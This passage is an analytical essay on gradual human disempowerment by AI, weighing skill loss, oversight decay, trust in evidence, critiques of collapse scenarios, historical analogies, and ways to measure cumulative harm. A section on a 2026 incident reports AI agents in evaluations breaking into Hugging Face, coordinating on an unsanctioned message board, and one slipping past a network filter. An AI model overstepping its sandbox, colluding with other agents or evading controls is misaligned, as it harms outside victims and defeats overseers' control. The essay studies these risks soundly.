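The most distinctive claim is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. In August 1991, a coup by hard-liners in Moscow failed within days, partly because elite troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated soldiers would not need human troops to cooperate. Similarly, strikes would lose their force if employers could do without the strikers.

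Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial test because they depend less on taxpayers. Several studies have found such governments less democratic on average, although political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which may mean strong institutions can survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. But Norway still needed people to run its schools, courts and army, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a government could do without people altogether.

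Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So people can keep political influence after the economy stops needing their labor. A defender could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that any order to cancel an election would still depend on those workers to carry it out. Every society so far has needed human work, so we can't settle the matter from history.

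This route to collapse has no triggering event, and each step could benefit the people who take it. A company saves money by replacing its accountants with AI, a ministry uses AI to answer letters faster, and viewers prefer a series that AI made for them.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the distortions they measured in individual chats could contribute to such a collapse. They expect people to compete with human-AI teams before competing with autonomous AI. If these teams outperform people working alone but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still nominally do it. The researchers' data give this little support so far, because the risk of distortion was highest in personal matters, where people rarely compete on efficiency, and lowest in software, where they often do.

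### How evidence, skill and oversight affect one another

Neither argument sets out exactly how trust in evidence, human skill and human oversight would affect one another. The table classifies the six possible links by their evidence. "Measured" means that studies have observed the effect in people, "plausible" means that related evidence supports the mechanism, and "conjectural" means that the link rests on reasoning alone.

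| Loss | Possible effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker skill | Worse oversight, because people miss more of AI's mistakes | Measured in individuals |
| Weaker oversight | Less skill, because people who stop checking lose practice | Plausible |
| Less trust in evidence | Worse oversight, because victims can't prove that a system failed | Plausible |
| Weaker skill | Less trust in evidence, because fewer people can verify a recording | Plausible |
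| Weaker oversight | Less trust in evidence, because nobody notices when software misjudges recordings | Conjectural |
| Less trust in evidence | Less skill, because employers stop believing work samples and learners gain less from real ability | Conjectural |

The effect of skill on oversight has the best support. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions presented as AI's misled the least experienced radiologists most often. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on finding errors, the skill they would need to review AI's code. Neither study followed people supervising a real system over several years, so the size of the effect in a workplace is unknown.

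The reverse effect is less certain. Staff in the CPR trial who practiced every month kept their skill much better than those who practiced once a year, so caseworkers who stop reading files will probably get worse at judging them. But doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no clear loss after using AI. Checking a machine's answers may also give people less practice than doing the work themselves. If so, they would lose skill even if they checked everything.

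Distrust of evidence could weaken oversight. For example, a tenant might say the housing office's chatbot told her to stop paying rent, and the office might call her screenshot a fake. Schiff and colleagues found that falsely dismissing a report as misinformation helped politicians more reliably when the report was text than when it was video, and a chatbot's mistakes usually leave only text. Nobody has tested whether such denials help a company or a public office. The office's own records could settle the dispute if it keeps them and a court can make it hand them over. Legislators could fairly easily reduce the risk to oversight by requiring both.

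Verification depends on the few people who can examine a recording well. If newsrooms and laboratories gave this work to software and stopped training examiners, they would have nobody to judge a disputed result. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence that examiners are losing their skill.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that selective public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People's abilities then deteriorate until they can no longer contest decisions, and their loss of influence becomes irreversible. The paper asserts these steps without measuring them. The last step needs further argument, because people who have lost an ability may be able to relearn it or find someone else who has it.

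Losses of skill and oversight could reinforce each other, but that doesn't have to end in collapse. Suppose a 10% loss of skill makes oversight 5% worse, which causes a further 2.5% loss of skill. If every later round shrinks in the same proportion, the total loss of skill comes to about 13%. It would keep growing only if each round did at least as much damage as the one before. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that reinforcing effects can stay within bounds and that people's responses can dampen them. Nobody has measured how strong the reinforcing effect between skill and oversight is.

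Trust, skill and oversight could also decline together without affecting one another, because cheap AI puts pressure on all of them. The declines would look much the same on a graph whether or not they were causing one another, but the remedies would differ. If hospitals restored their radiologists' skill, for example, oversight would improve only as much as the loss of skill had weakened it.

### Why earlier societies recovered

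Many civilizations have collapsed, and humanity survived all of them. Kasirzadeh raises this as an objection to her own argument. For example, the Greeks lost the ability to write after the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BCE. They regained it some four centuries later because their neighbors the Phoenicians still had writing, and the Greeks adapted their alphabet. The old Greek script was so completely forgotten that nobody could read it until 1952.

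Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilization, so a collapse in one region can quickly spread to the rest. She gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. If every society fell together, none would be left to carry on as the Phoenicians did. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from past regional collapses.

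The pandemic, however, shows only that disruption can spread. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year. The same connections that spread the virus let scientists share its genome within weeks of the first reported cases, and people were receiving vaccines before the end of 2020. Isolation has dangers too. It may have contributed to the end of the Norse settlements in Greenland, which had little contact with Europe by the time they disappeared in the fifteenth century. Nobody revived them. To answer the objection, Kasirzadeh would have to show that AI damages the connections people use for repair more than those that spread harm.

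Even a worldwide loss might not be permanent. People invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, so they could presumably invent it again, though that could take thousands of years. These precedents don't guarantee recovery, but anyone who claims that recovery would be impossible needs strong evidence.

### What permanence would require

Sienicki and Sienicki separate a severe disaster from three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilization that can't be reversed, and a permanent loss of human influence. They point out that evidence for one step toward an endpoint doesn't establish the next. Their accounting can be written as

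$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Here E means reaching any of the three endpoints, and C is a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. Kasirzadeh's route belongs to the first term on the right, and gradual disempowerment belongs mostly to the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and that humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding every endpoint if it does. The first term is then 20% × 5%, or 1%. Showing that the catastrophe is twice as likely would raise the term to 2%, but it wouldn't show whether people could recover. Nearly all of the 2040 scenario is about how the catastrophe happens. At the end, Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but she doesn't identify what would prevent people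 from rebuilding.

The best candidate for an unrecoverable collapse in Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is a loss of coordination. A society might still have its equipment, experts and knowledge but be unable to get them where they are needed, because communications have failed or people no longer believe official instructions. Lost trust in evidence could therefore matter a great deal. But Sienicki and Sienicki also note that local coordination may survive when wider systems fail. If one town can restore its water supply, its neighbors can learn from it, so anyone who argues that the collapse would be permanent has to explain why such repairs would never spread.

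The case for permanence is stronger for gradual disempowerment. After a blackout or a war, most survivors want to rebuild, and ruined institutions can do little to stop them. Disempowered people would face institutions that still worked but no longer answered to them. They would also have lost the jobs, money and political influence that people normally use to force change.

Dependence would make the change harder still. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, an organization may keep both the legal right to switch off its AI and physical access to it, yet have no workable alternative. The right to stop is of little use if staff have forgotten how to do the work. But organizations can prevent this by keeping some skilled people and testing their fallback systems. So even dependence becomes permanent only if nearly everyone neglects these precautions, or if the people who kept the skills no longer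 have enough influence to use them.

### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

When *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, several AI safety researchers objected that AI itself could warn people in time. Suppose a shareholder has an AI system that is *aligned* with her, meaning that it reliably does what she wants. She asks it what will happen if the company hands its board's decisions to AI, and it predicts that within ten years she will have no say in what the company does. She then votes against the plan out of self-interest, without a treaty or a public campaign.

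On this view, humanity as a whole could lose all its influence only if alignment failed. The critics still take seriously the danger that some people could lose their influence to others, because they expect AI to concentrate power in the hands of a few shareholders or politicians. One critic's version of the objection assumes that there is no hot global war and that societies don't give AI systems strong rights too early. In reply, one of the paper's authors expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first.

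The main reply is that good advice doesn't solve *collective action problems*, in which each person's sensible choice leads to a result that nobody wants. Suppose that several small states are in an arms race and each has a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to make binding threats first, or advise against sharing power because their own side could eventually lose. Partial cooperation may not be enough either, since the race continues if half the governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the others refuse.

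One author compares humanity's position to that of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have loyal human representatives. The representatives see the danger, but the group they speak for is small and too poor to act on a warning. Huge bids for the forest and taxes on it eventually force even the monkeys with investments to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

Competition could also discourage companies from deliberating over an AI system's advice. If the system can simulate a board meeting in seconds, a company whose directors spend a week discussing its recommendations may lose business to one that simply follows them. The most powerful AI systems may also serve companies and governments rather than individuals. An official's AI assistant might tell her that the government needs drastic reform but refuse to help her achieve it, because its rules forbid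 undermining the government.

The author who drew the comparison with monkeys isn't certain that loyal AI would fail. The disagreement depends partly on the empirical question of whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter at the same time. Better advisers could draft agreements and detect cheating, but they could also find new ways to cheat. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge even though it understood the danger of a race, which is a small example in support of the view that loyal AI could fail.

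The objection works well against the idea that people would drift into disempowerment without noticing, but less well if they can see the danger and would lose too much by stopping. If a few people ended up with the power, humanity would in a sense still be in control, but everyone else could permanently lose their influence. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, but for those excluded it could be just as unrecoverable.

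The objection also assumes that people can tell good advice from bad. A shareholder who had stopped second-guessing her adviser, as users can in Oberman's model, might still receive an honest warning about the board. But she would have no independent way to check it, and she would not know if a different adviser had left it out.

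## Would societies notice and correct the losses in time?

People can learn that they are losing ground without asking an AI adviser, for example by comparing notes. They can then respond by complaining, striking, suing, voting and occasionally smashing machines. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment leave out nearly all of this. Both accounts include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse, but no *negative feedback*, in which a growing problem provokes a response that shrinks it. If he is right, the slow route to catastrophe looks likely partly because these accounts omit the people who would block it.

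### People who fight back

Jedlička thinks a technology's effects depend on what people believe about it as well as on what it does. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A belief can also prevent the outcome people expect. For example, people who expect AI to take away their influence may organize early enough to keep it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations are strong enough to redirect AI development. This point could come before any technical breakthrough.

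Jedlička cites precedents for the opposition. English textile workers known as Luddites wrecked machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, but notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. One of his examples is the Writers Guild of America, whose members struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. They did this before AI had taken much of their work, so people can sometimes act on a slow harm while most of it is still ahead.

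He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. That could make losses less permanent, since a country that kept its skilled radiologists could help retrain radiologists in a country that hadn't.

The critique is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution, though they think automated security forces could prevent one. More importantly, a scenario that leaves out resistance may still be right about the ending, because resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts this, warning that past societies' apparent success in escaping technological traps may reflect survivorship bias, and that a government that crushes an uprising may delay change for decades. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. His argument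 therefore gives reason to expect a more turbulent future, though not necessarily a safer one.

Angry people may also attack the wrong cause. Jedlička remarks that what the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI led to it. Researchers with payroll data on millions of workers still disagree about how much of the shortage of jobs for young Americans AI explains. If remote work is the real cause, a successful campaign against office AI would not bring back the jobs where beginners learn.

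### The case for waiting, and for resilience

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes the most direct case that researchers can leave most work on this problem until later. It argues that if an AI system or a small group tried to seize power, others might not recognize the danger until it was too late, and whoever was seizing power would fight any attempt to stop them. A gradual loss of influence would instead give people time to study it as it develops and to respond far better than they could today. Powerful AI could help them, provided it wasn't deliberately sabotaging the work. And if everyone were losing influence, everyone would have a strong reason to reverse the loss.

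This argument depends on people noticing a gradual loss while it is happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that nobody notices before people have given up their authority. For instance, officers might check a targeting system's suggestions a little less carefully each year without ever deciding to stop checking.

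Waiting also uses up the time when losses are easiest to repair. In the earlier radiologist example, the decline seemed to level off for decades before it sped up again. A hospital that waited for clear evidence of a collapse would have had less than a decade to respond, and training one radiologist takes about that long.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change society. They think governments can rarely identify AI's harms in advance, so policy should aim at *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep essential functions going. Their measures include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early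 warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. They consider these worthwhile whatever AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about promoting open models and having several competing regulators, because these steps might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

In their reply to Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to contribute to serious systemic harms, such as lost trust and a weaker press, and think these would matter more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. But they doubt that such harms would be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. They also say they should have been clearer that resilience is meant for diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes. In slides also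 titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

AI may be weakening much of what makes societies resilient. A free press depends on readers who accept its findings, and a government's technical expertise depends on people who learned to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognize this, since they want extra protection for the institutions that AI weakens. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". The prescription is sensible, but the prediction holds only if societies keep funding the ability to repair losses that are still hard to see.

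Whether societies notice the losses in time also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. At the software company that set out to double its output, human review fell well behind in little more than a year. One company is not enough evidence about a whole economy, and some fields adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century. But people may most need to notice AI's effects in the places that adopt it fastest.

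Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. One of these predictions was that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An error in that prediction would affect how well societies can correct slow harms, because campaigns to fix them usually begin with a few people who have to persuade everyone else.

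### Competition, capture and crowded-out prevention

After objecting to the argument that AI could gradually disempower people, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to make the best case for it. In its scenario, about 20 companies make the leading AI systems and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of their rivals. They adopt beliefs that justify this, and buy assistants that play down the long-term harms. Those who see the danger use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence gradually shrinks, even though nobody silences them.

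The writer found this story more convincing than expected, but still guessed that a world in which all humans lose power despite solving the technical problem of alignment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That ratio is one person's guess after a couple of days' reading. The story does show why the loss might not be reversed even if everyone had a reason to want that, since each person might have a stronger reason to let somebody else go first.

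The institutions that should correct a harm may depend on the people causing it. Jedlička describes an American "tech-industrial complex" that can influence legislators, and expects workers and suppliers whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Even without bribery, a legislator whose district relies on a large data center could oppose restrictions in order to represent her voters.

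Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds a reason why even honest officials might neglect slow harms. It describes a future in which AI systems that compete for attention decide what officials see, so sudden, emotional events displace slower and more serious ones. An agency moves its analysts from prevention to the latest emergency, and an economist who could have forecast the next problem resigns because she is never left alone to work on it. After enough emergencies, the agency is very good at reacting but can no longer recognize a slow decline. Formal complaint procedures can make things worse. If AI auditors review citizens' objections and reject almost all of them, the agency can still point to the procedure as proof that people are in charge.

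The paper also presents a model. Let C be an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions and D the share of decisions it delegates. In slightly simplified notation,

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha u_t)$$

where u is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own capacity therefore loses 17% of it a year, and has about 6% left after 15 years. He puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years. Other values of δ and α give anything from 8 to 50 years, but every version has such a point, which he takes as a sign that the result is robust.

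This conclusion is much weaker than it looks, because the equation never allows capacity to grow. In the model, an institution that delegates any decisions loses capacity every year, so it eventually falls below any threshold. Jedlička's complaint about missing negative feedback fits this model better than it fits Kasirzadeh's argument. Sahoo's historical test also wrongly equates $150 billion of preventive spending with about 86% of the 2007 US federal budget, when the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Emergencies may well crowd out prevention in real agencies, but this paper doesn't establish how often they do or whether the agencies recover.

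A loss doesn't become permanent just because it goes uncorrected for a long time, either. Sienicki and Sienicki's test is whether people have some realistic means of restoring their influence, and they could still have one after competition, capture or distraction had delayed a correction by decades. It is harder to say how much harm such a delay would do, but three older cases of accumulated harm give some idea.

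### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this ozone. Nobody could have measured the damage from one spray can. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. They had records from the station going back to the 1950s to compare the new readings with. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors.

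Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, and every country has since ratified it. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances it bans, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) helps run a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Even with this success, full recovery would take almost 80 years from the treaty's adoption.

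The measurements have to continue for all that time, partly because one good year can be misleading. WMO (2025) attributes the small ozone losses of 2024 partly to natural variation, but credits the long-term recovery to international action. Measurements also help detect violations. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

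Ozone-depleting gases were unusually easy for governments to control, because a small number of companies made most of them and could sell replacements. The ozone layer could also recover naturally however much ozone had been lost, because sunlight makes new ozone from oxygen.

### Newfoundland cod

Fleets from many countries took about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968, far more than the stock could replace. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 and set catch limits, but its scientists overestimated how fast the stock was recovering. They relied partly on the catches of offshore trawlers, which stayed high because the boats had better equipment and the remaining cod gathered in dense groups. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the fish to come to them, complained during the 1980s that cod were becoming scarcer and smaller.

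When the scientists corrected their estimate, they advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set it at 235,000 because the lower figure would have put thousands of people out of work. In July 1992 a later minister, John Crosbie, had to close the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the government didn't formally end it until June 2024, when it set a limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch.

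Scientists still disagree about why the cod recovered so slowly. Two possible reasons are that small catches continued and that capelin, the small fish cod mainly ate, collapsed around 1991. Whatever the cause, stopping most of the fishing didn't bring the stock back within a generation. Crab and shrimp eventually earned Newfoundland more than cod had, but that did little to help villages without the boats or licenses to catch them.

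The Canadian fishery case weakens the objection that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge. Canada had scientists, a fixed border and a minister who could close the fishery with a signature. But its measure of the fish stock was misleading, and by the time the scientists had corrected it, an easy remedy was no longer available.

### Antibiotic resistance

In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin could breed bacteria that resisted it. Each course of antibiotics can help a patient but leave the hardier bacteria alive to multiply. In 1969 a British government committee recommended restricting antibiotics in animal feed. The European Union did not finish banning their use to speed up animals' growth until 2006.

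The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs it monitored. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. That was only slightly more than in 1990, when there were about 1.06 million, partly because far fewer young children now die of infections. The project estimated that resistance could cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050.

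Scientists have understood for 80 years what causes antibiotic resistance, but they haven't stopped it. Doctors can't stop using antibiotics, and they can rarely tell which prescription produced a resistant strain. No authority can limit antibiotic use everywhere. New antibiotics earn little because doctors should save them for emergencies. The American company Achaogen went bankrupt in April 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its new antibiotic.

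Results can be much better when someone has both a count of the harm and the authority to act on it. English hospitals had to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, and in 2004 the government told them to halve the number within a few years. Cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to under 3,000 in 2008–09, mostly because hospitals improved hygiene. This reduced infections without making the bacteria less resistant.

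| | Ozone layer | Newfoundland cod | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted gauge | Yes, with records from the 1950s | Misleading until the late 1980s | Good in some countries, patchy in others |
| Attributable cause | A few gases from known companies | Fishing, though people also blamed seals and cold water | Antibiotic use in general, rarely one prescription |
| Substitute | Other gases within a few years | Crab and shrimp for some fishermen | Few new drugs, which also lose their effect |
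| Authority able to act | Governments, through a treaty | Yes, but it acted too late | Within countries only |
| Repair from outside the damaged system | Yes, from sunlight | No | Partly, from new drugs and hygiene |
| Result | Recovery expected between 2040 and 2066 | Closed for 32 years | Still growing |

Three cases are too few to prove which of these conditions matter most, but none of the AI losses closely resembles the ozone case. There is no long-running measure of trust in recordings, the causes of its decline include thousands of anonymous forgers, and much of the repair has to come from newsrooms that depend on the same trust. Companies can measure their own oversight of AI and have the authority to restore it, but they compete with one another. Skill in licensed professions is probably the most hopeful case. A medical board could test doctors without their software and make them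 practice, as long as it acted while there were still people who could teach them.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 people had a chance to respond to a very visible failure of AI oversight. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

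The response to the hack was quick. On July 28, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote in *Fortune* that the hack had been just a matter of time and exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. The outside organizations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

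Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the company called for mandatory national regulation. These responses support Jedlička's critique, since nobody involved stood by passively.

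The correction was also incomplete. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, although the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, and by the end of the month it had reportedly shelved the release of the next version. The main federal response so far is a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies, but Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

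The case met most of the conditions that helped the ozone layer. The attack had a date, and the victim had a reason to investigate. OpenAI could identify its own agents and stop training them, losing weeks rather than years. The defenders also had help from outside the American AI industry. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company turned to a Chinese system because the safety guardrails of American models got in the way of its defense. If every capable model had had the same restrictions, Hugging Face would have had one less way to defend itself.

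A slow loss of skill or trust would lack most of these advantages. It wouldn't happen on a particular date, and no company could admit to causing it. Pausing the training of new models wouldn't restore radiologists' skill either, because hospitals would keep using the software they already had.

The attack can also be read more hopefully, as a survivable accident that revealed OpenAI had weaker control over its agents than it supposed. Other slow losses might also cause small accidents that people notice before the damage is permanent. This is plausible for weak oversight, because a badly supervised agent can injure an outsider who keeps records and complains. Accidents are less likely to reveal a loss of skill, since a tumor missed by an unpracticed doctor looks the same as one missed by a good doctor on a bad day. When people stop believing genuine recordings, usually no scandal follows,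 so newspapers have little to report.

The pauses and inquiries concerned security, so they also fit Sahoo's claim that vivid emergencies take attention from slower problems. They don't confirm it, because nobody has shown that the attack took staff or money away from work on skill or trust, and the alarm may have made some officials more willing to consider AI's other harms.

### Slow harms that did get a response

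Schools and colleges changed their rules on AI without any comparable event. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, then dropped the ban in May. Many college teachers returned to handwritten exams. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets used for such exams, had risen 80% over two academic years at the campus store of the University of California, Berkeley. No law required teachers to switch. They did so because they kept reading essays they suspected a chatbot had written, and because handwritten exams were a familiar, inexpensive alternative.

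Rules against using AI in exams were mostly meant to stop cheating, but they may also help protect skill, because a student who faces an exam without AI has a reason to practice without it. The rules do nothing for her once she has graduated and has no more exams to take.

Sweden responded to a slow decline in reading that people blamed on an earlier technology. Its ten-year-olds' average score on an international test fell from 555 in 2016 to 544 in 2021. The government decided that schools relied too much on screens and in 2023 set aside 685 million kronor, about $60 million, for printed books. It may have picked the wrong cause, since the pandemic had also disrupted schooling in many countries. But a regular test with a fixed scale was enough to prompt a response, even though no child had suffered a harm that anyone could report as an incident.

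Something similar happened in 2013, when the American aviation regulator advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. Some of the data came from accidents, but some came from ordinary flights.

The legal profession responded to AI errors after an embarrassing case. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Other judges began requiring lawyers to disclose or check their use of AI, and the American Bar Association issued guidance the following year. These measures help catch invented cases because opposing lawyers can look them up. They offer much less protection against young lawyers never learning to research a case without AI, since their briefs may still be accurate.

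The teachers, the Swedish government and the aviation regulator all had measurements that somebody was already taking for other reasons. Most working professionals have no comparable measurement of their skills. A lawyer or a radiologist who passed her final exams twenty years ago may never again have to show anyone what she can do without the software.

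## How could accumulated harm be measured and limited?

Environmental agencies, nuclear regulators and drug regulators have all found ways to add up harms that are too small to notice one at a time. Their methods suggest what a measure of accumulated AI harm would need.

### Three ways to count a total

Suppose a company wants to drill a gas well on federal land, beside a river that 200 other wells already draw on. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in effect since 1970, requires an American agency to study a major project's environmental effects before approving it. From 1978 the study had to include *cumulative impact*, the new well's effect added to the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) says that such an impact can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions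 taking place over a period of time".

The agency added up the effects on one place, using data from its own files, other agencies and the applicant. But NEPA only requires agencies to consider effects, not to avoid them. Opponents could sue an agency that skipped the analysis, but NEPA didn't stop an agency from approving the well even if it predicted that the river would run dry.

Even this modest duty has proved fragile. In 2020 the first Trump administration repealed the definition of cumulative effects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies were generally supposed to ignore effects that were remote in time or resulted from a long chain of causes, which describes most slow harms. The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored cumulative effects. In January 2026 the council, a White House advisory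 body, finished removing all its NEPA regulations. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) also cites a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court complained that NEPA reviews had become a roadblock.

Agencies now write their own procedures. The Department of the Interior dropped "cumulative" as a category of effects in February 2026. The department maintains that its staff must consider the same effects as before, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) interprets the same rule as removing that requirement. The department's handbook, quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, allows but does not require staff to analyze the effects of projects separate in time or place, which supports the center's reading. Congress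 passed a further permitting overhaul in December 2026, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) describes the bill as introduced, which would have narrowed parts of the analysis again.

Radiation protection has a firmer limit. Workers exposed to radiation wear a badge that records their dose, which German law limits to 20 millisieverts a year and 400 over a working life. A national register adds up each worker's doses, so a welder's total carries over when he moves from one power plant to another. When he reaches 400, he normally has to stop doing work that exposes him to radiation. Many countries, including the United States, limit a worker's yearly dose but set no lifetime limit.

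Regulators assume that every dose of radiation adds a little to the risk of cancer, and they set the lifetime limit at a total they considered tolerable, not at a point where radiation becomes dangerous. They don't have to prove which dose, or which employer, caused a particular cancer.

Drug regulators often have to find harms that nobody set out to count. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, as Vioxx, in 1999. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another trial found a higher risk than with a placebo. By then, about 80 million people had taken it. Later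 that year, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials and found that the data available by the end of 2000 already showed about twice the usual risk of a heart attack.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since built Sentinel, which searches the records of insurers and health systems for such patterns. These organizations keep their own data, run the FDA's queries and generally send back only summaries. Because the records include both prescriptions and illnesses, the FDA can compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't. It can then order a new study or a stronger warning, or move to take the drug off the market.

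The German register records radiation exposure by person rather than by source. AI harms with no single culprit could be tracked in a similar way. For example, a health ministry could track how many radiologists can still read scans without software, regardless of which companies supplied it. But AI harms have no common unit like the millisievert. There is no sensible way to add a faked video to a lost apprenticeship, so trust, skill and oversight need to be tracked separately.

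### When reports double and the product gets safer

Suppose hospitals use AI to read 100,000 scans in one year and report 200 serious mistakes. The next year they use it on 400,000 scans and report 400 mistakes. Reports have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2 mistakes per 1,000 scans to 1.

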